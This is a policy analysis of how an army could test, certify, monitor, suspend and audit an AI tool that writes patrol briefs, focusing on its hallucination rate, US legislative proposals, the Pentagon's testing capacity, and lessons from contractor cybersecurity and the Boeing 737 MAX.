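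Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve changes to a medical device in advance, by approving a plan for them together with the device. In its guidance on AI devices, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

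The brief writer's plan could cover new glossary entries, security patches and minor releases of the same model. For each, it would set a test, a pass mark and a way to restore the old version. The weak point is that a contractor using someone else's model may learn only that version 4.2 has become 4.3, whereas a manufacturer that trains its own model knows what it is about to change. If the plan accepted all "minor" releases, the model's vendor would decide what counts as minor, so the plan should require the differences-only test for every release.

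A short provisional certificate would suit a completely new model. If the brigade used the model for only 50 briefs a day, a quarter of the normal number, it could accept a hallucination rate of 1 in 300 and still expect no more than one uncaught consequential falsehood in 30 days. Allowing for clustering, testers would need about 2,600 clean claims, which five analysts could mark in just over a week. The 50 daily briefs would contain about 50 consequential claims, so auditing all of them would cover 3,600 in 72 days. If every one was sound and errors were independent, that would be enough to show that consequential claims meet the normal limit, which the full test never shows.

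The provisional certificate could last 90 days, with no renewal. Repeated renewals could allow a programme to keep a half-tested system in service indefinitely.

An army would probably need a frozen version for daily use, the differences-only test for updates, provisional certificates for new models and a full test once a year. Congress may also require retesting for weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require updated reviews when the AI in a covered weapon system is significantly modified, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The requirement wouldn't apply to the brief writer because it isn't a weapon.

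### Monitoring the system in service

Between tests, an analyst could check 100 randomly chosen claims a day against the field reports. At five minutes each, this takes just over eight hours. The analyst has to draw the sample from the briefs before officers correct them.

In 30 days the analyst would check 3,000 claims. About 2.5 of them would be false if the system were exactly at its limit, and about 15 if the rate had risen to 0.5 per cent. Suppose the army suspends the certificate when the analyst finds seven false claims in a 30-day period.

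| True hallucination rate | False claims expected in 3,000 | Chance of finding seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,200 (the limit) | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 600 | 5 | 24% |
| 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 15 | 99% |

The audit would almost certainly detect a sixfold rise but would usually miss a doubling in any one period. Lowering the threshold to six would catch a doubling 38 per cent of the time but raise the false alarm rate from 1 to 4 per cent. Checking a running total daily instead of every 30 days would also produce more false alarms.

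Even a large rise takes time to detect. At 0.5 per cent, the analyst would find one false claim every two days and reach seven after about two weeks. By then the brief writer would have delivered about 280 false claims, and the officers would have missed about three consequential ones.

The audit would be more useful if its 100 daily claims came only from the 200 or so consequential ones delivered each day, but it would then not cover the rest. Watch officers already read every brief, so they could tag the consequential claims as they read. After 36 days the analyst would have checked 3,600 of them, which addresses the biggest gap in the assurance case.

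Signals that take less work to collect can give an earlier warning. Software can count how many claims the filter blocks, how many template lines the system leaves blank and how long the reports are. If the filter normally blocks 5 per cent of claims and starts blocking 9 per cent, something has changed, although only a person can find out whether it is the model, the filter or the reports. Browne and Bailey also recommend a channel through which operators can report problems. Officers' reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because officers don't report the mistakes they miss, but one report of an invented regiment may be reason enough to investigate.

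### Suspension and fallback

The watch officer should be able to stop using the brief writer at once, without asking permission. The certifying body should be able to suspend the certificate everywhere, and a failed audit should suspend it automatically. Only the certifying body should be able to restore it, and only after seeing test results. If the brigade could restore it alone, a commander who needed briefs that night would have a strong incentive to decide that the problem was fixed.

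The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would similarly require each "high-consequence" AI application to have an accountable person or chain of command with the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override or shut it down. The Defense Department would also have to prepare fallback procedures and continuous monitoring before deployment. The bill automatically covers AI that supports lethal targeting, including intelligence fusion. The brief writer only helps to plan patrols, so the bill would probably cover it only if the secretary of defense designated its category.

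"Practical ability" is the important part, because a staff that has no other way to produce briefs can't really suspend the system. If an officer needs 20 minutes to write a brief by hand, 200 briefs a day take about 67 hours. Six officers on eight-hour shifts have a total of 48 hours, enough for 144 briefs if they do nothing else. The brigade would have to decide in advance which briefs to drop, and officers would need to practise writing briefs by hand, since the skill fades.

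Going back to the previous certified version is quicker and is the right response if an update caused the errors. If a new report format caused them, the previous version may fail in the same way.

After a suspension, the staff would also have to deal with the false claims already delivered. They would have to notify everyone who received a brief in the affected period and trace the consequential claims into later documents. If those claims no longer carry their original report numbers, the invented ammunition store could remain on a target list even after the army has switched off the system.

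### Would anyone have to report a hallucination?

Several proposals in Congress would create reporting duties for military AI. None had become law by mid-November 2026, and none of them names hallucination.

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a department-wide programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades mission performance or reliability. A near miss would also count if it could foreseeably have led to significant harm. The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline.

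A designated official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response, and could coordinate retesting or limits on deployment. In department-wide cases, operational use could not continue until the official confirmed that any planned fixes were in place, which is much like suspending a certificate. Another section would create a registry of the versions and performance of AI systems on the department's shared platforms. The registry could also record certificates and suspensions.

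In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and finds it unclear who would have to report. It also points out that the protection for people who report is limited. The draft forbids retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", which may not reassure a contractor whose report reveals a breach of contract.

The second proposal is the Banks–Gillibrand bill, S. 5601, formally the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. A small contractor that built the brief writer would fall below the $100 million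 threshold, although the developer of its model might not.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of learning that the problem was material. The 90-day statement mainly concerns security practices and incidents, so a company could sign it truthfully even if its model's hallucination rate had tripled.

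The notification system grew out of Gillibrand's June bill, which has similar deadlines and a more detailed list, mostly concerning theft, sabotage and tampering. The list also includes other behaviour that poses a significant risk to the department's operations, but only if the company had not previously disclosed it. Every major developer already warns that its models can produce false statements, so ordinary hallucinations would probably not qualify.

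The three texts might apply to the brief writer as follows. These answers are interpretations, and the final wording or regulations could change them.

| Event | House draft | S. 5601 | Gillibrand's June bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief invents a clear road and a patrol walks into an ambush | Yes, as operational harm | Unclear | Only if the risk was significant and undisclosed |
| An officer deletes a false claim before anyone uses it | Perhaps, as a near miss | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
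| An audit finds that the hallucination rate has risen to 0.5 per cent | Probably, as a loss of reliability | Only if it counts as a material flaw or worrying behaviour | Perhaps, if the rise was significant and new to the department |

The House draft comes closest to covering hallucination, but it is vague about which errors must be reported. At the certified limit, the brief writer makes about three false claims a day. Reporting them all would overwhelm the programme, while reporting only those that hurt someone would miss most of the warning signs. A certificate could fix this by making its hallucination limit one of the "approved guardrails", so that a failed audit would be a reportable incident but a single false claim, such as a wrong arrival time, would not.

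The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the authorisation act in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act after the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. S. 5601, introduced on 29 September, and Gillibrand's June bill both went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A milder House amendment on insider threats, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offers AI contractors voluntary guidance and does not require them to report incidents.

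An army needn't wait for any of these. It could use the brief writer's contract to require the contractor to report any change to the model before it takes effect and any failed audit within 72 hours.

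## Who issues the certificate and who audits it

The body that signs the brief writer's certificate must also be able to suspend it. That body has to rely on test results from a separate tester, and a third party has to audit them both. In the United States, the offices with the best claim to these roles have lost much of their staff since 2025, so the choice depends partly on which offices still have the people to do the work.

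### Four separate jobs

Certifying the brief writer involves four jobs.

- The tester builds the test set, runs the system, marks the claims and reports the numbers.
- The issuer decides whether the evidence meets the requirements, signs the certificate and can suspend it.
- The auditor checks the tester and the issuer, and reports to someone outside both.
- The commander decides whether to use a certified system and accepts the remaining risk, here one uncaught consequential falsehood every 30 days. If the Pentagon's rules class that as a high risk, a more senior official has to accept it.

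A body that did all four would have a conflict of interest over every doubtful claim. When a test allows no errors, a single label can decide the result. Suppose a patrol saw trucks loading fuel, and the system's brief says the trucks are preparing to attack. Under the marking rules that inference is unsupported, so the system fails. A marker whose office has promised the brigade a working tool by Friday may be tempted to call the inference reasonable, and if the same office runs the audit, no one outside it will review that decision.

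Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up classified tests of how well new AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves no outside experts to catch errors.

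The commander's job has to stay in the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the June presidential memorandum makes agency leaders and commanders accountable for how they use AI. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports this but warns that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. A brigade commander can't tell from briefs whether one claim in 100 is false or one in 1,200, so holding the commander accountable is fair only if someone else has supplied an honest error rate. The commander should be free to refuse a certified system or restrict it further, but not to certify one.

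### The candidates compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, and "access" means access to the model and its version records.

| Candidate | Independence | Clearance | Access | Skill | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Weak | Full | Best, through the contract | Knows the system | Varies |
| Service test agency | Moderate | Full | Through the programme | Strong on operations, uncertain on AI | Uncertain |
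| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Strong in law | Full, but short of secure rooms | Through the programme | Strong on test design | Very short |
| Pentagon's AI office | Weak | Full | Good | Strong on AI | Very short for assurance |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST | Strong | Would need cleared staff | Agreements with some developers | Strong on AI, weak on operations | Unknown for military work |
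| Cleared private assessors | Depends on who pays | Full at some centres | Through a contract | Varies | Short, to judge by cybersecurity |
| NATO's review board | Strong | Depends on each nation | None of its own | Mainly policy | Not public |

The programme office has the contract, so it can demand version records and will probably be the first to hear of a change. But because its job is to deliver the system, it should give evidence to the tester and the issuer and should not test the system or issue the certificate itself.

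Each of the older US services has an operational test agency separate from its programme offices. The Army's could supply watch officers, exercises and markers with security clearances, which the brief writer's test needs more than it needs experts in neural networks. The agencies may still lack skill with AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force tested AI through ad hoc processes and had no service-wide cadre of AI experts, though that finding covers one service and is three years old. A service test agency is a good choice to run the test but a weaker choice to issue the certificate, because it answers to the same leaders who want the system.

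The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest legal position. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office mostly oversees tests that the services run, which is close to the issuer's job.

The Pentagon's AI office has more relevant technical skill. Formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, it became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Maven sits under this office, so the office would be certifying its own platform. It used to report to the deputy secretary but now belongs to the department's chief technology officer. One of its leaders told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)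 that the move had made it "much more focused on execution of capability". That aim is sensible for delivering software but poorly suited to a certifier, which may have to reject it. The office would also be setting the standard, because the Section 1533 team works under it.

It has become harder to see who is responsible at the DOD's frontier AI organization. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the organization's website now names only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme. An issuer should at least publish the name of the person who signs the certificate.

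The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a civilian body within NIST. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. NIST's 2026 evaluation platform, which grades models on data that vendors don't hold, would also help check a test method. But neither the center nor the platform has a brigade's field reports or watch officers. Nguyen also notes that the June memorandum brings testing into the national security agencies, whereas the Biden administration had sent frontier models to NIST. An army could still ask NIST to review its marking rules and statistics.

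Cleared private assessors could be non-commercial organisations. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors under the June executive order. They already have secure buildings and government contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend on the Pentagon's money rather than developers'. A centre that tested the brief writer would therefore need funding that the programme office couldn't cut after a bad result.

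NATO's Data and AI Review Board is the least developed option. Defence ministers created it in October 2022, with one nominee from each member state, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. NATO (2023) announced in February that the board had begun work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year. No finished standard appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the board is still working on one. In the board's founding text, NATO asks its own AI projects to assess themselves periodically and to comply with the standard "once issued". Member states may choose whether to use the board's tools. The board could help allies agree on a method, but it has no visible means of testing a language model.

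### Testing capacity after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He defended the wider policy in a speech that November, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

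A serious argument for the cuts is that a brigade without the brief writer may learn of an ambush too late, a risk that never appears in a test report. But by May 2026 the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts, according to a letter from members of the Senate and House armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted the office's civilian posts before and after the order. These totals add up the figures for each area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

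| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on the size of the office before the cut. The lawmakers' letter quotes GAO as saying that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while Military Times (2025) put the earlier staff at 94, including 82 civilians. On either count, the order removed more than 60 per cent of the civilians. The office has since recovered some posts, but few in land warfare, which would presumably handle a tool for a brigade staff.

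The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of undocumented faults reaching troops. Military Times points out that GAO identified this risk but did not confirm any case of it happening.

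GAO also found damage not reflected in staff numbers. The order halted a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which keeps the Pentagon's test data, and this disrupted the office's access to those data for about two months. Staff also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The order also eliminated senior civilian posts. The lawmakers' letter quotes GAO's finding that these posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. An issuer needs that standing because it may have to tell a general that a system has failed.

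The office might not oversee the brief writer even if it had more staff. By February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to prototype and field systems quickly. Staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid testing requirements. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such programmes. A law on hallucination certificates would have to include that requirement and also cover software that an army simply buys.

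The AI office has a similar shortage. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The department-wide council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI. According to War on the Rocks, the division had just begun building clearer test processes when it lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order.

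War on the Rocks argues that the department fills this gap with vendors' own benchmarks, an arrangement it calls "rent-a-bench", and that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI at the necessary scale. The article is commentary and gives no count of the decisions that are based on such benchmarks, but its argument is consistent with GAO's staffing figures.

Separating the jobs would make the shortage easier to manage. A full test of the brief writer takes analysts about 870 hours. Fifty such tests a year would need more than 20 full-time people, or about half of the operational test office's civilian posts. If reviewing an assurance case took 80 hours, issuing 50 certificates would need only two or three people (all illustrative figures). The office could therefore issue certificates at close to its present size if others did the marking. Congress has helped somewhat by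 requiring the secretary, in the 2026 defence authorisation act, to request enough money for the office to fulfil its duties, according to the lawmakers' letter.

### Lessons from contractor cybersecurity

The Pentagon has already tried using private assessors in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The program began in 2020, a year after the department's inspector general reported that contractors weren't consistently applying the security controls their contracts required.

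CMMC then took more than five years to reach contracts. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* describes a review in 2021, a simpler version later that year, and a long wait for regulations. From November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves. A second phase was due on 10 November 2026 and would have required outside assessments for many contracts, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July.

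Officials said the scheme was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Some suppliers had told Reuters that compliance cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that they faced long waits for audits, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) also reports a shortage of assessors. The department gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes, and the scheme was still under review at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department is meanwhile relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments.

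A hallucination scheme could fail in the same way if it required certificates before there were enough people to do the testing. It would be safer to start with target nomination and other dangerous uses, and to extend the requirement as more markers are trained. The government should pay for the test and choose the assessor. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 870 hours of marking would cost $87,000, a serious sum for the small contractor that built the brief writer. An assessor whom the contractor chose and paid would also have a reason to be lenient.

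The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to write a security framework for AI systems and, as far as feasible, to implement it as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC. The framework must cover poisoned training data, tampering, theft and insider threats. The secretary must also weigh its security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A status report was due in mid-June 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted soon afterwards that the deadline had passed.

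Section 1513 does not mention accuracy, so an assessor could confirm that nobody had tampered with the brief writer's model without checking any of its briefs. The framework would still help a certifier by requiring a contractor who held the test software to protect it from theft, because the framework covers software that developers use to evaluate an AI system's trustworthiness.

Certification may also be politically difficult, because Executive Order 14409 explicitly rejects a new licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A hallucination certificate would only determine which models the army may use, and for which tasks. It wouldn't be a licence, because companies could still build and sell any model they liked.

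### Lessons from the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out many of its checks. In 2019 its acting head told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Commercial flying had become very safe under this arrangement, so delegation can be reasonable.

Certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

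The House transportation committee's Democratic majority reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The brief writer's limit depends on a similar assumption about how often reviewers catch errors, and a vendor that measured a low rate would have the same reason not to report it.

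Boeing had also given MCAS more power late in development, and key FAA officials didn't know. If a vendor changes its model after the test, the system in use is likewise no longer the one that testers examined. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. A contractor's test engineers might feel similar pressure in the month before a delivery date.

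A law of December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf. An army could borrow both measures. It could let a vendor run the tests that only a developer can run, such as comparing a model before and after training, as long as the vendor had to disclose bad results. The independent test set, the marking and the trial of reviewing officers should stay with the government or its assessor.

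### What an auditor would do

The auditor of the brief writer's certificate would start by checking the records to confirm that testers fixed the list of windows before running the system. If they planned 530 briefs and reported on 520, the auditor needs to see the other ten, because discarding ten bad briefs could turn a failure into a clean result. The auditor would also look for earlier failed attempts and check that the digital fingerprint on the certificate matches that of the model in the brigade's headquarters.

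Next, the auditor would rerun part of the test with different markers. The markers could check one brief from each of 50 unused windows in the independent set, a total of 1,000 claims, in about 83 hours. One hallucination would prove little, since a system exactly at its limit has a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one. If the auditor reopened the case at four hallucinations, and errors are independent, a system at its limit would be wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the time. A system that hallucinates on 0.5 per cent of claims would be flagged 74 per cent of the time, and one that hallucinates on 1 per cent almost always.

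Planting errors is a better way to audit the markers than rechecking their original labels. A system at the limit would make about nine hallucinations in the 10,400 claims of the full test. If the markers missed all nine, an auditor who re-marked a random tenth of the claims would have only a 61 per cent chance of seeing any of them. If the auditor instead slipped 30 false claims into the briefs before marking began, and the markers found all 30, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent of errors like those. The auditor would therefore have to be appointed before the test.

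The auditor would review the access log for the independent set of withheld data and compare that set with everything the contractor has received. They would also check whether analysts had removed too many ambiguous reports from the answer key.

The auditor should interview watch officers without their superiors present, asking whether they have the original reports open when they review a brief and whether anyone has pasted a brief into a target folder. The auditor can then check their answers against the logs. An officer who approves a 20-claim brief after 40 seconds has spent an average of two seconds on each claim, regardless of the review described in the use statement.

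Auditing the issuer mostly means reviewing its decisions. If the issuer has approved every application, the auditor should read the weakest few to see whether they deserved approval. The auditor should also check whether the people who signed the certificates have worked for the vendor, and how quickly the issuer suspended certificates after failed audits.

Such a report might go to the Pentagon's inspector general or to GAO, and there are precedents for both. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) examined how the office made AI policy and acquired AI products. An inspector general has easy access to classified programmes, but the president can dismiss one, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. GAO is more independent because it answers to Congress, but it can only make recommendations. In their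 letter, the lawmakers complain that, by August 2026, the department and the services had addressed none of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO report on weapons testing.

Audit findings should therefore have automatic consequences. For example, the certificate could lapse 30 days after a serious finding unless the issuer has published a reply or, for a classified system, sent one to the armed services committees.

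### What secrecy prevents

Outsiders can't repeat a test on classified reports, so the public has to trust the auditor. Some results should stay secret even if the reports used in the test are harmless. If an enemy learned that the AI system writing the briefs fails most often when two patrols disagree, it would have a reason to stage contradictory sightings.

Much of the certificate could still be public. An enemy would learn very little from the limit, the number of claims that markers checked, the number of hallucinations they found, the expiry date and the auditor's overall opinion. US law already requires something similar of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who must send Congress an unclassified version of the annual report at the same time as any classified one. But the lawmakers' letter says that by the end of July 2026 the department had removed all of the office's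 unclassified annual reports from its website. A law on certificates should therefore require an agency outside the Pentagon to keep a public copy.

### Recognising an ally's certificate

A Polish brigade might want to use the American brief writer based on its American certificate. That certificate covers one army's report format, English text and American watch officers, so Poland could reasonably accept some of the evidence but would have to replace the rest.

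| Evidence | Could Poland accept it? |
|---|---|
| Marking rules and statistical method | Yes, if both countries have agreed on them |
| Identity of the model, filter and settings | Yes, if Poland can check the fingerprints |
| Hallucination rate | Only after a check on Polish reports |
| Reviewers' catch rate | No, because Polish officers have different training and workloads |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | No, because Poland is responsible for its own forces |

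The check on the hallucination rate could resemble the auditor's rerun, with 1,000 claims from Polish reports and rejection at four errors. It would take about 83 hours of marking and would detect a large difference, but proving that the system meets the limit on Polish reports would still require a full test. An unclassified test set from a joint exercise would also let both countries' markers label the same briefs and find out whether they mean the same thing by "unsupported".

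More than 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and accept one another's security certificates for commercial computer products, but generally only up to a modest level of assurance. Allies could treat certificates for military AI similarly, recognising those for administrative drafting fairly freely but repeating the tests for target nomination.

The natural place to start negotiating this would be NATO's working group on AI assurance, which the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division co-chairs, according to a Pentagon budget text on HigherGov. The division has filled only three of its ten posts.

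### Would an outside certifier slow fielding?

The strongest evidence against a distant certifier comes from the National Academies committee, which wants more testing. It concluded that AI needs "radically deeper" integration between designers, testers and operators than traditional systems do. It warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would probably cause unnecessary delays, and that a rigid process might reject a system that performed better than expected because it missed some narrow requirement. An official in Washington may also not know that a watch officer can tolerate a wrong arrival time but not a wrong grid reference.

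These are good reasons to keep the tester close to the brigade, but weaker reasons to let the programme office sign the certificate. The issuer needs to understand the evidence and be free to reject it. It can learn what matters to a watch officer from the use statement and a few days in the headquarters. The same committee wanted a senior official to champion AI testing across the Air Force, but didn't propose giving the job to the service's chief data and AI officer, because testing needs its own expertise.

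An outside issuer would add some delay, though probably less than its critics fear. Marking 10,400 claims takes five analysts a month whoever signs the certificate. An 80-hour review by one person would add two weeks if it started after the marking, and less if the issuer had already agreed to the test plan and read the assurance case during the marking. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that independent assessment takes time and money, but considers this manageable where research centres already have contracts and secure facilities. The issuer could grant a provisional certificate for a new model that the brigade wants within 30 days.

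In an emergency, a commander may want to use an uncertified system. Forbidding this outright would be unrealistic, and sometimes wrong. Instead, the commander should have to sign for the decision by name, state how long the exception will last, and notify the auditor, who can then see whether emergency exceptions have become the usual way of getting systems into service.

The most practical arrangement for the US Army would be for its own test agency to run the tests, with extra markers from a research centre, and for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to issue the certificate. The inspector general could audit individual certificates, and GAO could examine the whole scheme every year or two. This would need no new agency, but Congress would have to add hallucination certificates to the director's duties and pay for the staff to issue them.
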